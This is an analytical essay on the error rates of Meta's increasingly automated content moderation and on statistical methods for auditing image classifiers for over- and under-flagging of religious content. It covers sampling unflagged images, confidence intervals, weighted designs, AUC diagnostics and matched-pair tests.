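Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that large language models had replaced Meta's human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta's goal for some categories was at least 90% by the end of the year.

In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's moderation systems often remove posts they should leave up and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) adds that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that employees say users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations.

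Both accounts could be accurate. If the new systems made 50% more decisions than people had, with a 13% lower error rate, total mistakes would rise by about 30%. The systems could also be much more accurate than people in English but less accurate in Arabic or Hindi. And an employee who handles complaints sees the mistakes but not the far larger number of correct decisions.

The 13% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how often the systems are wrong. Mistakes per 100 decisions could have fallen from 20 to 17.4, or from 2 to 1.74. The figure also combines every kind of content in the tests. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a test set, 50 of them on religious images. A system that makes 870 mistakes has made 13% fewer, even if 100 of them are on religious images, twice as many as the reviewers made.

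Meta's own results suggest that the gains vary widely by subject. In its March announcement of the systems, Meta (2026) reported that they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. If the later average of 13% includes solicitation, the systems must have improved by less than that on some other content, or done worse than people. The announcement also gave results for scams and impersonation, but none for religious content.

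The company's figure for wrongful removals has the same weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts them at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because nearly all posts are acceptable, this is close to an overall false positive rate for removals by software and human reviewers combined. But if religious images were 1% of posts, and Meta wrongly removed 1% of them and 0.09% of everything else, the overall figure would still be below 0.1%, at 0.099%. Religious images would be wrongly removed about eleven times as often as other posts.

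The figure also doesn't show what share of removals are mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company removed less than 1% of content for breaking its rules. Within the published limits, Meta could have removed 0.08% of content by mistake and either 0.8% or 0.2% in all. One removal in ten would be wrong in the first case, and four in ten in the second.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

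Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, except those run by smaller companies, to describe their automated moderation, state its precise purposes and safeguards, and publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Most services must report once a year. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Article 42 also requires them to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states.

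The Act doesn't require platforms to break down error rates by what an image shows, so a platform can comply without calculating a rate for sacred art or clergy. The breakdown by language is only a partial substitute. It might reveal that a classifier does worse on Polish posts than on German ones, but it doesn't have to cover Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi, which are not official EU languages.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate of automated moderation. A platform could publish the share of automated removals it later reversed. Suppose its software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 200 of the wrongful removals, and the platform restores 150 of those posts. The reversal rate is 1.5%, although 10% of the removals were mistakes. Neither figure is a false positive rate, and neither counts the violations the software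 missed.

Meta's own reports are more detailed in some ways, but they don't separate errors by religion. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* sorts its data by policy area. For hateful conduct, it covers how common violations are, how much content Meta acted on, how much of that Meta found before anyone reported it, and how much content users appealed. This category combines attacks on Muslims, Jews and Christians with attacks on every other protected group. Meta's summary of its reports for the first half of 2026 gives the error figure only as a global total.

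Meta plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If that system misses the same coded attacks on Jews or Muslims as the classifier does, those attacks will be neither removed nor counted in future figures.

Two other parts of the Act could help more. Article 17 requires platforms to tell users in the EU why they restricted a post and whether they used automation in the decision. A user in the EU with Arellano's complaint should learn whether software was involved. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, including risks to freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Researchers could ask for the breakdown by topic that platforms can leave out of their public reports.

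### Claims of deliberate suppression

Some religious users believe that platforms restrict their faith on purpose, partly because errors sometimes occur in clusters. In July 2017, Facebook blocked more than 20 Catholic pages at about the same time, most of them Brazilian and some with millions of followers. Independent mistakes would almost never affect so many large pages of one faith at once, so the page owners had good reason to suspect a common cause.

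According to Catholic News Agency, Facebook restored the pages, apologised and blamed a spam detection tool. This explanation is plausible, though the page owners had no way to check it. Catholic pages may post the same prayers and pictures on the same days, which a spam filter could misclassify as a coordinated campaign.

Rules about spam and security still cause errors of this kind. During a day of protest in October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Wallace reports that Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day to its network security systems. A church that posts heavily at Easter might set off similar rules even if no classifier assessed its religious imagery. It is also easy to see why users distrust explanations that change overnight.

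Selective reporting can make ordinary errors look like a pattern. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, gives Meta's counts for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day in total. If religious images made up 1% of all posts and the same share of false positives, Meta would make more than 5,000 mistakes a day on religious images with no bias at all. A religious organisation, which would hear mostly from its own members, could fill a long report with genuine examples from one week.

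A general fault can add to the impression of religious bias. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period. A parish that lost several photographs then could reasonably have thought that someone was targeting it, even if secular accounts lost just as many.

BSR's study of Meta's moderation in May 2021 is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than any list of incidents, because it compared two groups. It found that Meta removed too much Arabic content and, by comparison, too little Hebrew content, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Palestinians who complained of unequal treatment were therefore right about the errors, though BSR found no intentional bias. Meta commissioned the study, which is some reason to doubt that conclusion, but the other findings were critical of the company. The study also compared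 languages rather than religions, and many Arabic speakers are Christians.

People working for Meta made some of the decisions that believers might attribute to an algorithm. A contractor's employee added the al-Aqsa hashtag to the blocked list, and Meta defended leaving up the video of the Muslim campaigner. Staff also decide which symbols go on the lists that the Oversight Board examined in its ruling on dual-use symbols. Such choices can burden one faith more than another even if no one intends to suppress that faith, and retraining a classifier wouldn't correct them.

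Proof of intent would probably have to come from inside a company, as an instruction or a message between staff. A dispute over Brazil's 2026 presidential election shows that such records can emerge. According to Wallace, the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that President Lula's accounts faced restrictions that his opponent's did not. Meta blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined that explanation.

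The prosecutors' argument is good evidence against purely random failure, but a technical fault can also be one-sided. A classifier that has learned to score pictures of mosques too high will consistently restrict Muslims more than Christians, even if nobody at the company intends this. No comparable internal record has emerged from the religious incidents described above, so deliberate suppression remains possible but unproven in those cases.

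## How to audit error rates across topics

For each topic, an audit has to count both the acceptable images that the classifier wrongly flags and the harmful images it misses. The misses are much harder to find because they are scattered among a huge number of acceptable images that nobody has reviewed.

### Fix the policy and the topics

The auditor first writes down the policy, the classifier's version, the threshold and the planned comparisons. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing results can reach almost any verdict. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, showed this with a text model that wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women. Its rate of stereotyped keywords exceeded 5% for all four groups when it continued stories, but stayed below 5% for all four when it wrote personnel memos. An auditor who tested only one kind of document could have published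 either result, depending on the kind. In an image audit, the choice between news photographs, memes and museum pieces could matter as much.

Next, people should sort the images into topics without seeing the classifier's scores. If the auditor used the classifier to select sacred art, and it recognised crucifixions in paintings but not in weathered carvings, the topic's error rate would leave out any errors the classifier made on the carvings.

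Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers label 450,000 comments with the religions and other identities each one mentioned. They used a model only to select some of the comments, so that workers would see enough relevant ones. An image auditor can use a commercial detector of religious content in the same way, as long as people decide the final labels and check a random sample of the images the detector did not flag.

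Topics should be narrow, so that opposite errors for different faiths don't cancel out. Each topic also needs a secular counterpart, such as judges in robes for priests in vestments.

### Sample flagged and unflagged images

Reviewing only the flagged images lets auditors measure the classifier's precision and count its false alarms, but not its misses. Auditors may be tempted to do this because flagged images are few and many of them violate the policy. But a classifier that correctly flagged one hateful image a year would have perfect precision, however many others it missed. Reviewing only flagged images also biases later corrections. If developers hear only about wrongful flags, every fix will tend to make the classifier more lenient, and they won't see the additional hateful images it misses.

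The auditor therefore also needs a random sample of unflagged images. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in legal searches, where lawyers must estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. In one simulation, a search retrieved 500,000 of 5 million documents, and lawyers could check 5,000 in total. Taking about 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest gave close to the most precise estimate of the share of relevant documents found. But that split left too few retrieved documents in the sample to estimate precision well, so an auditor who wants to measure both kinds of error needs a more even split or a larger sample.

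Reviewers should see the two samples mixed together, without knowing which images the classifier flagged. Otherwise they may defer to it.

### Choose who labels the images

Members of a faith may recognise an insult that outsiders miss, or see nothing wrong with an image that outsiders find alarming. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 828 people in the United States on 6,822 short posts about eight groups, including Muslims and Jews. Each post got three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed about posts on Jews, outsiders were more often the ones who saw harm, while disagreements about posts on Muslims were split about evenly. The posts were machine-written text, so the percentages may not apply to images.

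In *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people of varied gender, age and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, and analysed the raters' 5,372 comments. They did not recruit by religion, so the study can't show whether believers judge religious images differently from other people.

The researchers used a language model to find moral concerns in the comments. Comments about purity, a concern linked to disgust, and comments about care for others were both associated with higher ratings of harm and lower agreement between annotators. "Religious" was among the ten words in the prompts most closely tied to comments about purity. Annotators may therefore disagree more about religious images than about most others, though the study did not measure agreement on those images separately.

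The study also found that some groups were stricter in general. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated how harmful the images were to them personally at 0.98 on average, and men at 0.77. The pattern of differences between women's and men's ratings barely changed when the researchers left out 350 images about gender or sex. The same people should therefore label both the religious images and their secular counterparts. If a strict panel labelled only the religious images, the classifier would seem to miss more violations among them even if it treated both topics alike.

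Most datasets reduce disagreement between annotators to one final label per item. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, describes this as appropriate when the labels are meant to apply one fixed rule, but counterproductive when the aim is to record how people differ. An audit can serve both aims by asking annotators whether an image breaks the written policy and whether they find it harmful, then using only the first answer to calculate error rates.

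People will still disagree about the first question. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in the HateXplain dataset. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Religious satire often falls on that boundary. The auditor should keep every vote and calculate one set of error rates from insiders' labels and another from outsiders' labels.

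Insiders also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders still obscures differences within a community. A Catholic and a Baptist may judge a joke about a statue of Mary differently, so one Christian reviewer is not enough.

### Compute both error rates

Suppose an auditor collects 100,000 religious images, and the classifier flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers check all 2,000 and find 600 violations, so the other 1,400 are false alarms. They also check a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged images and find 5 violations, or 0.5%. If that share holds for all the unflagged images, the classifier missed 490 violations.

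False positive rate = 1,400 / (100,000 − 600 − 490) = 1.4%

False negative rate = 490 / (600 + 490) = 45%

The second figure is based on five images, and another random sample might have contained two or nine. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. For 5 violations in 1,000 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, or from about 159 to 1,140 misses. The false negative rate could therefore be from 21% to 66%. The false positive rate stays at about 1.4% across this range, because reviewers checked every flagged image and the misses are few compared with the acceptable images.

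Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually a little too wide. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a weak assumption about the number of violations, updates it with the sample and simulates the range of likely results. Here it gives roughly 24% to 64%. The simplest textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is a poor choice because it gives an interval from zero to zero when a sample contains no violations.

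If 0.5% of unflagged images are violations, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 61% of the time. An auditor could then report that the classifier missed nothing, even though the Clopper–Pearson interval for the false negative rate would extend to 86%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system an incentive to keep the sample small.

Whose labels are used can affect the estimated error rate as much as sampling error does. Suppose insiders consider 8 of the 1,000 unflagged images to be violations and outsiders only 3, while the two groups agree about the flagged ones. The estimated false negative rate is then 57% by the insiders' labels and 33% by the outsiders', and a larger sample would not close that gap.

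### Sample more near the threshold

Most unflagged images are obviously harmless, so labelling thousands of them is a slow way to find misses. If the classifier works at all, violations should be more common among images that scored just below the threshold. The auditor can sample those images more heavily, then weight each sampled image by the number of images it represents.

Suppose 9,800 of the unflagged images scored just below the threshold and 88,200 scored much lower. Reviewers label 2,000 from each group and find 91 violations in the first and 1 in the second. Each labeled image from the first group represents 4.9 images (9,800/2,000), and each from the second represents 44.1. The estimated number of missed violations is 91 × 4.9 + 1 × 44.1, which is again 490.

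| Unflagged images labelled | Violations found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 5 | 490 | 21% to 66% |
| 4,000 at random | 20 | 490 | 33% to 56% |
| 2,000 near the threshold and 2,000 elsewhere | 91 and 1 | 490 | about 40% to 54% |

With the same 4,000 labels, the weighted design narrows the interval by about a third. Leaving out the weights would make the estimate badly wrong. Reviewers found 92 violations in 4,000 images, or 2.3%, and applying that share to all 98,000 would give a false negative rate of 79%.

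The best way to divide the labels is a rule called Neyman allocation. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets it out, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to

N × S

where N is the number of images in the group and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, S is the square root of p(1 − p). The products here are about 2,040 and 1,970, so an even split is close to ideal. An auditor doesn't know the rates beforehand, but a small pilot sample can supply rough values.

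The gain depends on how well the scores predict the errors. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested such designs on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. The savings in labels ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. A classifier that gives very low scores to coded antisemitic memes would be hard to audit this way, because its misses would be scattered through the group that the auditor samples at the lowest rate. In the example, finding one more violation in that group would add 44 to the estimated misses.

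### Compare the topics

The auditor repeats the process for secular images. Suppose the classifier flagged 1,500 of 100,000, reviewers confirmed 750 of those as violations, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged images contained 4 more violations.

| Topic | False positive rate | False negative rate | 95% interval for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious images | 1.4% | 45% | 21% to 66% |
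| Secular images | 0.8% | 34% | 13% to 57% |

Reviewers checked every flag and the counts are large, so it is clear that the classifier over-flags religious images compared with secular ones. It may also miss a larger share of violations in religious images, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. An honest report would state the first result as a finding and describe the second as unresolved.

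The risk of a chance finding grows with the number of topics. An auditor who compares both error rates for 20 topics makes 40 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a bias that doesn't exist and they are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 40 and accepts a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.125% of the time. Confidence intervals that meet this standard are about 65% wider, so the correction makes real biases harder to detect. A better approach is to name a few main comparisons in the plan and use the rest only to suggest what another audit should test.

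### Find out which fault is responsible

An auditor can use the three AUC comparisons described earlier to distinguish a score shift from weak separation. Subgroup AUC compares violating and acceptable images within the topic. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares the topic's acceptable images with violating images from outside the topic, and BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares the topic's violating images with acceptable ones from outside it. Borkan and colleagues simulated several faults to see how they affect these measures.

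| Simulated fault | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic scores much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Topic scores much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Weak separation within the topic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Topic scores slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A low BPSN AUC with a normal subgroup AUC therefore suggests that scores are shifted upward, with a risk of over-flagging. A low BNSP AUC with a normal subgroup AUC suggests a downward shift, with a risk of misses. A low subgroup AUC means weak separation, whatever the other two values are. In the earlier invented example, hateful religious images scored too low while acceptable ones scored normally. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC would both fall to 0.76, and an auditor who looked only at the BNSP AUC would mistake weak separation for a simple shift.

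As the last row of the table shows, a small shift in scores can move many acceptable images over the platform's existing threshold while barely changing any AUC, as long as it doesn't push acceptable images above violating ones. The AUCs help explain error rates but can't replace them. They also need the same sampling weights as the error rates, or the images near the threshold will count for too much.

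### Change only the religious element

Matched pairs show whether a religious element itself causes errors. The auditor keeps the scene and changes only that element, much as FBHM keeps a meme and changes the group. For example, the auditor could use two photos of the same man on the same bench, one with a clerical collar and one with an ordinary collar.

Suppose an auditor tests 500 harmless pairs. The classifier flags only the religious version in 30 pairs, only the secular version in 10 and both in 5. The auditor sets aside the 5 pairs when testing for an effect of the collar, because the classifier treated both versions alike. If the collar made no difference, the 40 pairs with only one version flagged should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests. The collar raises the false positive rate by 4 percentage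 points, from 3% to 7%. The auditor can use hateful pairs to test for misses in the same way.

These figures describe the effect of the collar in staged scenes and can't replace error rates measured on real uploads. The change may also alter the correct label, as it would if the auditor replaced a temple's swastika with a lotus in a picture of a rally.

Image generators make it easy to produce such scenes in bulk. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, generated images from prompts that combined several features, such as an object's colour and background. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five features with five options each give 3,125 combinations, but a set of 25 can include every pair of options. Such a set would help an auditor look for problems that arise only when two features appear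 together, such as a face veil and a night scene.

Generated images can also mislead auditors. Metzen and colleagues warn that a generator may leave out the feature that the prompt asked for, or draw something else. An auditor who asks for a harmless Sikh procession and gets men brandishing swords may record a correct flag as a false alarm. Metzen and colleagues use the median result for each prompt so that a few bad images don't dominate. The median can reveal classifier errors that affect most images, but it would look normal if a classifier wrongly flagged 20% of generated nuns. For content moderation, people should check every generated image against its prompt.

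A generator may also change more than the auditor intended. Vladimirova and colleagues note that tests which only swap an identity may not separate its effect from that of related cues, such as names or visual details. If a prompt replaces "priest" with "imam", the generator may also change the man's skin colour, the street and the weather. Generation faults can also affect the human labels. Wang and colleagues found that annotators sometimes took distorted faces as signs of pain or harm.

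### Search for topics that nobody listed

An auditor can test only the topics that someone thought of. Automatic slice discovery looks for others by grouping similar images on which the classifier often fails. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, define an error slice as a coherent subset of the data on which a model consistently underperforms. The images in a slice share an attribute, which counts as an error attribute if

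e(S with label y and the attribute) ≫ e(S with label y but without the attribute)

Here S is a set of images, e is the error rate on S, y is the correct label, and ≫ means "much greater than". If y is "acceptable" and the attribute is a clerical collar, the two sides of the inequality are the false positive rates for images with and without a collar. If y is "violating", they are the false negative rates.

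The software first turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then clusters images that have similar content, correct labels and classifier predictions, which groups similar mistakes together. Finally, it searches for words that appear more often in descriptions of the misclassified images than in descriptions of correctly classified images from the same class. For religious images, these words might be "veil" or "incense".

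Liu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays by training classifiers with planted faults. The score was the share of the top ten images in the best slice that belonged to the faulty group. When the fault came from too few training examples of one kind, clustering by image content scored 62% and a search without clusters scored 30%. When they corrupted 30% of the labels in one group of training images, both methods scored about 67%. Slice discovery may therefore perform poorly where labels are unreliable, as they can be for religious satire.

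Choosing clusters because they contain many errors also leads an auditor to overestimate their error rates. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on everything and an auditor divides 10,000 images into 200 random groups of 50. There is about a 91% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 14% or more. If that group contains several images of minarets, it will look like evidence of bias against mosques. The auditor should use one set of images to find a cluster, describe it in words, and then measure its error rates on a new set that people have sorted by that description.

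### Test on images known to be safe

A full audit is expensive, but anyone with access to a classifier can measure over-flagging on images already known to be acceptable. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, did this for three filters for "not safe for work" content, mainly sexual images. They used 11,106 pictures of people from Google's Conceptual Captions and 11,628 from Microsoft's COCO, two public datasets, and compared the results by perceived gender. They treated every picture as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

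| Filter | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, a conventional image classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier, trained on CLIP's output | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance, Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures in a control set without people, so its false alarms depended heavily on the presence of people. The researchers then masked random parts of the wrongly flagged pictures to see which parts mattered, and found that the classifier relied mostly on women's faces.

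The design can't measure under-flagging, because the test images include no violations. Leu and colleagues decided against adding any, citing a lack of reliable datasets and ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. They acknowledge that a low false positive rate can mean a filter lets harmful images through.

The same design would suit religious images. An auditor could collect 2,000 photographs of worship, 2,000 of clergy and 2,000 works of sacred art, have people check each one against the policy, and add secular images from the same sources. If a classifier flagged 40 of the 2,000 clergy photographs, its false positive rate would be 2%, with a confidence interval from 1.4% to 2.7%. Using the same sources matters because CLIP-classifier flagged images of women more than three times as often in one dataset as in the other.

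The comparison images should also match the religious ones in other traits that affect the classifier, such as gender. CLIP-classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men in Conceptual Captions. Comparing nuns with male office workers could therefore make this gender gap look like a bias against religious dress. The filter could also seem to favour the clergy if bishops were compared with female office workers.
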